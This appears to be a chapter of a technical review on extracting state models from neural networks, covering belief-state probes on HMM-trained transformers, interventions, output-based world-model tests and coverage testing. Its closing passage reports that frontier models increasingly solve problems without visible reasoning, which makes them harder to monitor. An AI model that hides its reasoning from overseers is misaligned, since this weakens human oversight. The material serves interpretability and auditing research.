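A reader who starts with a belief of 1/3 for each state and sees A updates to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The reader then sees B. The machine may have changed state before it output B, so the probabilities first become 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiplying them by each state's chance of producing B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescaling gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the reader had seen only B, the belief would have been (0.075, 0.85, 0.075), so the earlier A still affects the belief.

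Two histories with the same belief give the same probabilities for every continuation, so they count as the same state under the strict definition for a random machine. Mess3 has three hidden states but infinitely many possible beliefs, which form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Any finite set of clusters can therefore only approximate them.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and recorded its final vector $a$, which has 64 numbers, for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and constant $c$ that best predict the correct belief $b$:

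$$b \approx W a + c.$$

The recovered beliefs reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0003 to 0.0004. The fit was about as good when the researchers found the map using only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every vector to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the pattern on the data.

A network that predicts Mess3 well has to encode the belief in some form. The probability that the next symbol is A depends only on the probability of state 1, and the same holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3. Anyone who knows the network's predicted probabilities for the three symbols can therefore work out the belief without looking inside the network.

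A second machine provides a harder test. It outputs two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For a reader who knows where each group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it still matters because the two together determine the third.

The transformer represented such beliefs with different activations. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely followed the distances between the correct ones ($R^2 = 0.95$), but not the distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). No single layer contained the whole pattern, which appeared only when the researchers concatenated the activation vectors from all layers.

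A network may also track several machines at once. In Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), *Transformers learn factored representations*, a transformer reads a stream of 432 symbols produced by five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the five would take 242 dimensions, whereas tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained network used about 10 and represented the processes in directions at right angles to one another. Clustering whole vectors could hide this structure, because five independent three-state machines have 243 combined states, which are much harder to understand than five three-state diagrams.

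### A decodable state that has no effect

A linear map can recover a belief from directions that have no effect on the network's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen showed this on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They fitted the map to all sequences of up to eight symbols. Then, for a chosen belief, they made the smallest change to the network's final vector that would make the map read out that belief, and compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the correct ones.

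| Method of finding the directions | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the effects of interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression decoded the belief best but hardly changed the output. The reason lies in how it weights each direction. If $v$ is a principal component of the activations, its weight is

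$$w = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is its covariance with the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of examples. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero, while ridge regression uses a positive value to discourage large weights.

Suppose the network uses one direction, which has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and ignores a second, which has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.25 and 10. The smallest change that raises the map's reading by 1 moves the activations by only 0.0025 along the first direction and by 0.1 along the second. Ridge regression with $\lambda/n = 0.1$ gives weights of 0.24 and 0.01, and the smallest change that raises the reading by 1 moves the activations by about 4 along the first direction.

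In the Mess3 network, one direction carried 91.5% of the ordinary map's weight, though its variance was about $10^{-18}$ and may be just rounding error. On new sequences, the ordinary map still decoded beliefs about ten times more accurately than the ridge version, so that test didn't expose the problem. Changes along the ridge directions worked, so the failed intervention didn't mean that the network ignored the belief.

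Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of well-known people. Changes along the ordinary regression direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no change, while changes along the ridge regression direction reduced it to 7.1. The direction trained on interventions reduced it only to 6.4, so even that direction gave at most partial control. Activations had a variance of 3.8 along the ridge direction, compared with 25,570 along the largest principal component, so compression could discard the ridge direction, like the direction for false answers described earlier.

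### Replacing one state with another

Interventions can also test clusters. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* trains two-layer transformers to predict the output of HMMs with four hidden states and six symbols. Three versions of the HMM have the same transition probabilities but differ in how clearly each symbol reveals the hidden state. The errors in the table are KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another and equal zero when they match.

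| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Transition error, trained network | Transition error, untrained network | Output error, correct cluster centre | Output error, wrong cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

With clear symbols, the clusters gave nearly the same transition probabilities before and after training. An untrained transformer's vector presumably still encodes the symbol it has just read, and that symbol usually reveals the state. Recovering the correct transitions is therefore weak evidence of what the network learned. Training clearly helped only in the middle version.

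The last two columns come from an intervention that replaces the network's vector with the centre of a cluster. The network's predictions should then match the symbols that the corresponding hidden state produces. With clear symbols, the correct centre reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, and the wrong one increased it. With barely informative symbols, the choice of centre made no difference, so the clusters were not usable states. The clustering procedure received the correct number of states, which made the test easier.

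The activations in these experiments appear to come from the last layer, and Emneby and colleagues also changed the final vector. A transformer never uses that vector when it processes later symbols, so neither test can show that one state leads to the next.

A transformer might not need such a link between states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) find in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel form of the Bayesian update. A network that works like this would recalculate its belief at each position from the earlier symbols, without passing a finished belief forward.

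To test the whole machine, an experimenter has to replace a state and then let the network read more symbols. Suppose a network imitates the q/r device. The experimenter runs it on r, copies the activations that supposedly hold the state into a run on q, and continues that run with rq. If the network uses the copied state, it answers "no", because the new r counts as the second one. Otherwise it answers "yes". Continuing with a single q would not distinguish these cases, because the answer is "yes" in both state 0 and state 1. The experimenter also has to leave the other activations unchanged, because copying all of them would make the network continue the run on r, whatever its states were.

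### High accuracy without separate states

Standard transformers cannot represent every automaton. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) analyse transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits and receive no information about token positions. They prove that such transformers can recognise a regular language only if its smallest finite automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. The q/r device meets this condition because it only moves from 0 to 1 to 2, but the parity machine fails it because it moves back and forth between its two states.

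Their experiments are consistent with the proof. They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The transformers reached 100% accuracy on all five languages that the theory allows. On the other seven, the best results ranged from 52.1% for parity to 90.0%. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, learned all twelve languages perfectly, so the training data were sufficient.

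Li and Cotterell then trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three languages. A prediction counted as correct if the language's automaton allowed that symbol. On the two languages that meet the condition, LDP-1 and LDP-2, accuracy was 100%, and a linear classifier could separate the automaton's states in the network's activations. On RDP-1, whose automaton does return to earlier states, the best accuracy was 98.3%. The activations for different states overlapped, and even a nonlinear probe could not identify the states perfectly.

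The network doesn't keep the states of RDP-1's automaton apart, yet the automaton allows more than 98% of the network's predictions and would therefore look like an excellent model of it. Accuracy is also lower over whole strings than per symbol. If errors were independent, only 18% of 100-symbol strings would contain none.

### Automata that write down their states

A transformer can get around this limit by writing down each state as it goes, as in Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. In their simplest task, the network adds numbers and starts again from 0 at 60, so the inputs 20, 50 and 15 give the states 20, 10 and 25. In their hardest task, each input is one of the 60 even permutations of five objects, and the state is the permutation produced by applying all the inputs so far. Transformers that wrote out every intermediate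 state were nearly perfect on sequences of the lengths they were trained on.

To find where the network calculates the next state, the researchers ran it on two prompts with different correct answers. They copied one component's activations from one run into the other and measured how much the answer probabilities shifted. Changing the attention heads' activations had little effect. The small networks that follow attention mattered most, particularly the one in the first layer at the position of the current input and those in the last layers at the position of the latest written state. The last of the 12 layers accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

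The researchers then sorted the neurons in these small networks by transition rule. The 60 inputs and 60 previous states form 3,600 pairs, and 60 of these lead to each new state. For each neuron, the researchers listed the 60 pairs for which it contributed most to the correct answer. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of these pairs led to that state. They could assign 90.0% of neurons in the last layer, 79.6% in the layer before it and 38.7% in the one before that. In a random list of 60 pairs, typically only about four would lead to the most common new state.

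The percentages are still weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers calculated a neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by how strongly it promotes the state that the pair leads to. A neuron that strongly promoted one state would therefore match that state perfectly even if it were equally active for all 3,600 pairs.

Another of their measures avoids this problem because it uses only which neurons are active. Prompts that led to the same state activated nearly the same neurons in the last layer, and prompts that led to different states had almost no active neurons in common.

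A simple intervention is to put errors in the written states. Zhang and colleagues found that changing earlier states had almost no effect, but changing the latest one reduced the network's accuracy on the next state to 1.7%. In these tasks, the same input always takes two different states to two different results, so a network that continues from a wrong state must give a wrong answer. Evidence that the network's answers were the ones that follow from the altered state would be more convincing. After training on texts with such errors, the network was right 89.6% of the time, apparently because it learned to recover the correct state from its activations at the previous step.

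Unlike a real automaton, this one also has a limit on sequence length. In networks trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs, accuracy fell from 99% at length 20 to 24% at length 24 and zero at length 30. The transition diagram could be right for every step in the training range and still be wrong for longer sequences.

### Hidden Markov models in a prompt

Pretrained language models can predict the output of an HMM from a sequence in their prompt. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models sequences of up to 2,048 symbols from 234 HMM settings, without further training. As the sequences got longer, the models' accuracy generally approached that of a method given the HMM's true probabilities. The models also outperformed the Baum–Welch algorithm in the comparisons made, even though it was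 given the correct number of hidden states.

The models converged slowly or not at all when an HMM was very random or its earlier states had a lasting influence. Across the HMMs, the time for an earlier state's influence to halve ranged from one step to about 69. The method that knew the true probabilities also did poorly in the difficult cases.

These results don't show how the models make their predictions. When an HMM forgets quickly, a predictor given the true probabilities but only the latest symbol is nearly as accurate as one that uses the whole sequence. The models could therefore predict well by tracking a belief or by using a few recent symbols.

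A year later, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tried to tell these possibilities apart. They compared 12 models with standard algorithms on 75 HMMs and kept three candidates:

- A linear window method adds up a contribution from each of the last few symbols.
- A nonlinear window method learns a separate prediction for each combination of recent symbols. With eight symbols and a window of four, there are 4,096 combinations.
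- A spectral method counts single symbols, pairs and triples, then uses the counts to update a belief-like state at every step.

No candidate algorithm matched the models on all the HMMs, so the researchers looked for each algorithm's intermediate results inside Qwen-3-1.7B. They took 1,024 pairs of sequences for which an algorithm's intermediate results differed. At one layer and position, they replaced the entire vector, only its largest principal components, or only as much as was needed for a probe to read the other sequence's result. If the model used the result, its prediction should shift towards the one that fits the other sequence.

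In HMMs with noisy symbols and long memory, a probe could decode the correct belief from the first three layers, but replacing even the entire vector there did not shift the prediction. Presumably, later layers could still get the original information from earlier symbols, which the replacement did not change. In later layers, all three replacements shifted the prediction.

A prediction based only on the latest symbol was also easy to decode in these HMMs, but replacing it had almost no effect. In HMMs with clear symbols and short memory, where the latest symbol is nearly sufficient, the same replacement worked almost as well as replacing the correct belief.

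Across both kinds of HMM, the linear window method had the strongest effect among the candidates. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the best prediction from a short window rather than carrying out full Bayesian updating. This conclusion depends partly on how they measured success. For the window method, the result they replaced was already a set of scores for the next symbol, and success meant that the model's output matched the algorithm's prediction. This measure favours an algorithm that predicts like the model, even if the model works differently inside. In the noisy HMMs, the linear window method's predictions were also the closest to the model's.

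OLMo-2-1B is the clearest example of the gap between decoding a belief and using it. A probe recovered the correct belief well, but replacing part or all of the vector with values from another run did not steer the predictions. Replacing the entire vector after the last layer must reproduce the other run's prediction exactly, so if replacement failed even there, OLMo's ordinary predictions did not follow the belief that the probe found.

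### From known machines to ordinary text

Nobody has a complete list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect that a belief over all of them would need more dimensions than a language model's vectors have, so a model could keep only a compressed version. It could compress the belief by tracking independent factors separately, but the factors in ordinary text are unknown and may not be independent.

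One compromise is to hide a known state machine in realistic text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions. A Markov chain chose the direction, keeping each one for about 20 tokens on average before moving to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new transformer then trained on the documents without being given the directions.

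A linear probe on this transformer explained about half of the variance in the correct belief ($R^2 = 0.49$). It picked the right state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process. These results are much less precise than those on Mess3.

Most of this success didn't require learning the transitions. In a second set of documents, the chain jumped to any other state with equal probability. A transformer trained on these had no ring to learn, but the probe still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original documents. The planted states affect word choice, so a network can recognise the current state without knowing which states tend to follow it.

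Jerpelea also found that averaging activations by state can mislead. The average vectors of the eight states formed a ring in the correct order, but this could be because activations retain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change of state, the ring disappeared from the two largest components but remained in other directions, where the correct order fitted better than any of the 2,519 alternatives. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so it is unknown whether the transformer uses either the belief or the ring.

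Beliefs in pretrained models may also have shapes that a linear map describes poorly. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model reads numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose average and spread can change partway through. The researchers choose the distribution, so the right answer is still known. The model's estimates of the average and spread lie on curved surfaces in its activations. After a change, the predicted average adjusts quickly, while the predicted spread first widens and takes about 300 tokens to settle.

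In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B on web text without a list of states. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into many separate features, grouped related features, and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape, with corners that might represent hidden states. Thirteen groups met this criterion.

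Such a shape can also arise when separate features respond to separate contexts, so Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than the group's best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, while none of three randomly assembled groups passed either.

One of the five, whose corners seem to represent text in the first, second and third person, also responded best when Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner. Another model identified the intended corner in 42% of the resulting texts, compared with up to 36% for the random groups. However, this group had passed the prediction test only near its corners. In the interior, where a belief would be divided between several hidden states, the best single feature predicted better for 42 of the 50 tokens tested.

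## What extraction adds to testing outputs and to reading single activations

An analyst who suspects a fault in a network can test its outputs, train a probe on its activations or extract a state model. The table compares these three approaches and covers only state models built from recorded activations.

| | Output tests | Probe at one position | Extracted state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Answers only | Activations at one position, with labelled examples | Activations at every step of many texts |
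| What it can miss | Faults that no chosen input triggers | Properties that nobody thought to label, and which state follows which | Differences that the grouping removes, and states that no recorded text reaches |
| Main cost | Writing the tests and judging the answers | Labelling the examples | Recording and storing the vectors, and comparing many settings |
| Claim it supports | The network gave this answer to this input | The activations contain this information | The recorded states tend to follow one another in this pattern |

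Finding information in a network with a probe or an extracted model does not show that the network uses that information. Showing this requires an intervention, as the experiments on belief states made clear.

### Inside or outside, one case or many

Comparisons of these methods often merge two distinctions. A method can use a network's activations or only its answers, and it can describe a single case or the network's behaviour as a whole. All four combinations exist:

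| | One case | Behaviour as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Checking one reply | Learning an automaton from yes-or-no answers |
| Activations | Probing one text for truthfulness | Counting moves between clusters of vectors |

Song and colleagues call LUNA, a method in the bottom right cell, "holistic" in comparison with methods in the bottom left cell. This comparison doesn't cover LUNA's advantage over output tests. If that advantage comes from looking at whole sequences, an analyst might get it without using activations.

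### Testing for states from outputs alone

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test whether a language model treats equivalent histories alike. They apply the strict definition of a state by comparing which continuations the model allows after each history. The test needs only the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations.

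The usual test is whether a model's next token is valid, but this can be far too easy to pass. In one published example, two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid next move in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column.

Telling such positions apart requires longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second, each ending at the first step that is invalid from the second. Suppose a taxi at one corner can go east and then north, while a taxi at another corner can go east but cannot then go north. The boundary between the two corners includes "east, north".

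Let $B$ be the true boundary and $D$ the set of all continuations that are valid only from the first state. Let $\hat B$ and $\hat D$ be the same sets according to the language model. Two scores compare them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|}.$$

If two histories lead to the same state, $D$ is empty. The precision for that pair is therefore 0 if the model allows any continuation after the first history that it rejects after the second. If there is no such continuation, Vafa and colleagues set the precision to 1. They call the average over many such pairs compression precision. For pairs that lead to different states, they report both precision and recall, and call them distinction precision and distinction recall.

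They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives the origin, the destination and then the direction of each turn, such as north or southeast. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after small changes to the distances, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
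|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These models do very well on both an ordinary output test and a probe. The first model also found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips. But it allowed different continuations after the two routes in 90% of the pairs that led to the same place and had the same destination. The probe could read the taxi's location from the last layer, yet the model's predictions still depended on how the taxi had got there.

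The distinction scores are harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. A model that has seen only shortest routes has little reason to give a legal but pointless turn that much probability. This counts as an error because the scores depend on which turns are legal. The random-walk model has no bias against pointless turns, so its failure on half of the compression pairs is the clearest result. Even this test is strict, since a pair fails if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other.

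To see whether the errors matter, Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones. The table shows the share of trips that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

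The shortest-route model's training data contained no taxis going the wrong way, so unfamiliarity could explain its collapse on detours just as well as an incoherent map could. The random-walk model handled detours despite failing half of the compression pairs, so a low compression score doesn't always predict failure on detours.

The researchers also extracted a map from the routes that the random-walk model wrote. Their program kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever it could, and added false ones only when a route would not otherwise fit. The map has streets that run in impossible directions and pass over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to real routes at the model's error rate, the map extracted from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone do not explain the false streets.

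This map is a model extracted without using activations. It summarises what the transformer writes, but the transformer may not contain anything like it. For example, the network whose predictions fitted an automaton 98.3% of the time did not keep the automaton's states apart.

Because the test needs no activations, it also works on closed models. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 and seven other language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression precision was 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models are old, but testing newer ones this way would still require the correct automaton for the task, which nobody has for ordinary conversation.

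### Testing how a model learns new tasks

A follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tests whether a model carries its states over to new tasks. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, train the model further on a small sample of inputs with these labels, and compare its predictions on other inputs. If the model uses the states, it should give the same prediction for inputs in the same state and, over many random labellings, often give different predictions for inputs in different states.

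On both measures, 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. In the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board, a transformer trained on game records scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, while an untrained one scored 0.71. Training lowered the score for distinguishing different boards from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet around 90% of the trained models' preferred moves were legal.

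Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the models tended to make similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves. When they trained a model to write out the board, it often wrote a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. Merging states 0 and 1 of the q/r device is the same kind of error.

They also trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. The same search recovered the law from a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

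The paper gives two reasons for not relying on probes. A network's activations may contain several descriptions of the state, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. A probe's result also depends on how the researcher describes the state. In Othello, for example, probes give different results when pieces are labelled black or white than when they are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. Comparing predictions avoids the second problem because it depends only on whether two states are equal.

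The method requires permission to train the model but not to read its activations. It also measures something slightly different from the taxi test, because a model could use a state correctly in its original task and still fail to apply it when learning a new task from a few examples.

### Markov chains over an agent's visible steps

An AI agent leaves a record of steps such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. An analyst can model these steps without looking inside the language model, as *Automata from Agent Traces* did. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to them, with one final state for success and one for failure. The chain is meant to show what a single pass rate can't, such as how much raising the step limit would help.

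The program describes each step by features such as the type of tool or an error code, and clusters similar steps into $m$ states. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, and $c_i$ is the number of all moves out of $i$, it estimates

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{c_i + m + 2}.$$

Adding 1 to every count keeps rare moves from getting a probability of zero. The probability of success within $d$ steps is then

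$$R(d) = e^\top \left(I + Q + Q^2 + \dots + Q^{d-1}\right) r,$$

where $e$ marks the starting state and $r$ lists the probability of immediate success from each state. Suppose an agent has just one working state, from which each step leads to success with probability 0.15, to failure with probability 0.05, and otherwise back to the same state. It eventually succeeds in 75% of runs, but in only 37% within three steps.

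The program accepts a chain only if it passes two checks:

1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05.
2. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters as BIC does, compares the chain with one in which the next step depends on the previous two. The simpler chain has to come out ahead.

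Each check can catch failures that the other misses. If an agent plans before every tool call and always succeeds on the third call, its chain passes the second check, because knowing the last two steps predicts the next one no better than knowing only the last. The chain fails the first check because it predicts that a third of runs will succeed on the first call, and none does. The researchers also generated 15 sets of traces in which the next step depended on the previous two. The first check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, accepted all 15 chains, while the second, the comparison of chains, rejected them all.

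The program also reports how uncertain each probability is. For one simulated agent, the estimated chance that a retry leads straight to success was 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. The interval is wide because the estimate is based on few retries, which the 3.4% alone would not show.

In the main test, the researchers simulated seven agents by generating traces from Markov chains, then fitted a chain to half of each agent's traces. The predicted success curves came within 0.053 of the curves for the other half, and all seven chains passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. These results show that the program can recover a Markov chain when one generated the traces, but the paper says they don't prove that real agents behave like Markov chains.

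### Using internal states to choose tests

Internal states can also help an analyst decide what to test. Programmers have long measured how much of a program's code a set of tests runs, on the principle that a test can't find a fault in code it never reaches. Du and colleagues apply this idea to speech recognition in DeepCruiser, using the abstract states of their Markov model in place of lines of code. If the training recordings visit the states $S_M$ and the tests visit $S_T$, the coverage is

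$$\frac{|S_T \cap S_M|}{|S_M|}.$$

The program picks a recording and changes it slightly, for example by adding noise or raising the pitch. If the transcript changes too much, the program reports a failure. If the transcript is acceptable and the altered recording reaches a new state, the program adds that recording to the pool so later tests can build on it.

Twelve hours of testing, starting from 100 recordings, raised coverage from 26% to 43% with ten intervals per component, and from 5.5% to 28% with 100 intervals. Altered recordings that shared fewer states with their originals tended to have more transcription errors. Du and colleagues conclude that seeking new states helps find faults.

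The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. A larger change to a recording would both alter its trace and spoil its transcript, so the two effects would be correlated even if the states were useless for choosing tests. The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison, 12 hours of random changes without guidance. Du and colleagues also define measures that count transitions but test only the one that counts states, so the experiments can't show whether the order of states matters.

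Transitions did better in a later comparison. In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) extracted state machines from small recurrent networks that recognise handwritten digits or spoken commands, by grouping the activation vectors into 15 to 100 clusters. For each coverage measure, they checked whether a network's accuracy on the inputs the measure picks out differed from its accuracy on all inputs. The difference was statistically significant in all ten combinations of network and extraction method when they counted familiar transitions, but in only five when they counted familiar states. It was also significant in all ten when they counted inputs that ended in a state where no training input had ended.

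Statistical significance is easy to reach here, because each comparison used 1,000 sets of 1,000 inputs. A measure could also reach it by picking out inputs that are easier than average. To show that coverage is worth pursuing, the researchers would have to compare how many faults are found by test sets with high and low coverage.

Golshanrad and Faghih also used the state machines to predict when a network would make a mistake. They trained a decision tree on six features of each trace and reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 when the states came from a grid. The table shows how much each feature contributed to their tree.

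| Feature | Importance |
|---|---|
| Share of training inputs in the final state with the same predicted label | 0.777 |
| Number of such training inputs | 0.134 |
| New transitions | 0.050 |
| Average transition probability | 0.019 |
| New states | 0.013 |
| Probability of the whole trace | 0.006 |

The top two features, which together account for 91% of the total, depend only on where the trace ends. The path to the final state adds little, although a tree can understate a feature that overlaps with another. A probe on the last vector, or the network's confidence in its answer, might therefore predict mistakes about as well, but Golshanrad and Faghih compare their clusters only with a grid.

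Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) question whether tests should aim for high coverage. In *RNN-Test*, they measure coverage without an extracted model. One measure, for example, counts a unit as covered when it has the highest activation in its vector. Across three networks, they found only weak correlations between coverage and how badly the tests disrupted the network, and some of the correlations were negative. They advise against judging a testing method by the coverage it achieves.

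They still found coverage useful for guiding the search. The table gives the share of altered recordings that made DeepSpeech perform worse.

| How the method chose the changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Coverage of individual neurons | 10% |
| Random noise | 41% |
| Coverage of hidden states | 40% |
| Coverage of memory cells | 55% |
| A standard attack that raises the network's error | 90% |
| RNN-Test's own attack, combined with state coverage | 100% |

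State coverage easily beat neuron coverage, but one version did no better than random noise, and both versions did much worse than a direct attack. Adding state coverage to the standard attack did not change its 90% success rate. The test set contained only 20 recordings, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. Coverage seems to add little for someone who already knows what counts as an error and can calculate how to increase it. It could be more useful for finding unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, which these success rates don't measure.

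### Whether state diagrams help people find faults

An extracted model is meant to help people understand a network, but very few studies have tested whether it does. Wang and colleagues tested this for DeepSeer, which draws the network as a state diagram and lists the words and phrases that typically lead to each state. A user can also follow the trace of one sentence to see how the network's prediction changes word by word.

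The study involved 28 programmers with varying experience of machine learning. Some used DeepSeer, and the others used LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs similar to the one in question, without examining its internal state, and shows which words mattered most. The participants first had to describe how a trained network behaved, then explain why it had misclassified certain texts.

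Participants who used DeepSeer gave more insightful descriptions, were more precise about the network's limitations and suggested more useful improvements. They also identified the causes of the wrong predictions more accurately.

But the two groups differed in more than the diagram. DeepSeer uses activations, gives an overview of the whole network, lets users search for similar examples and shows them phrases that often lead to mistakes. LIME explains single predictions without using activations. Any of these differences could have helped the DeepSeer group. A fairer test of the diagram would give both groups the same tool and hide the states and transitions from one of them. The study also can't show whether people would benefit from a diagram of a language model, which might have hundreds of states.

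### What output tests do better

The most direct way to find out whether an assistant will help someone write malware is to ask it for that help. A harmful reply shows that it will, without clusters, labels or thresholds. An extracted model always adds some error, because grouping states can hide real faults and suggest false ones.

Output tests therefore determine whether a fault suggested by an extracted model is real. The search used internal vectors to find the string 25.net, but the string was evidence of a fault only because the email network accepted it.

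Testing outputs also requires less access to the model. Most people who use the strongest models can't record their activations, but anyone who can send a prompt can test the reply. The same test still works if the provider replaces the model, whereas clusters and probes fitted to the old model's activations would have to be rebuilt. Using activations also doesn't guarantee better results. In the comparison on false answers, one method that used only outputs did better than PoLLMgraph's Markov chain.

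When a model writes out its reasoning, its output contains a partial record of the steps as well as the final answer. This record may be becoming less complete. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report that the UK AI Security Institute published in May, describes how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. A later report from the institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A tester can still check whether the answer to such a problem is right, but has less text from which to reconstruct how the model reached it. Testers with access to the model's activations can still examine those.
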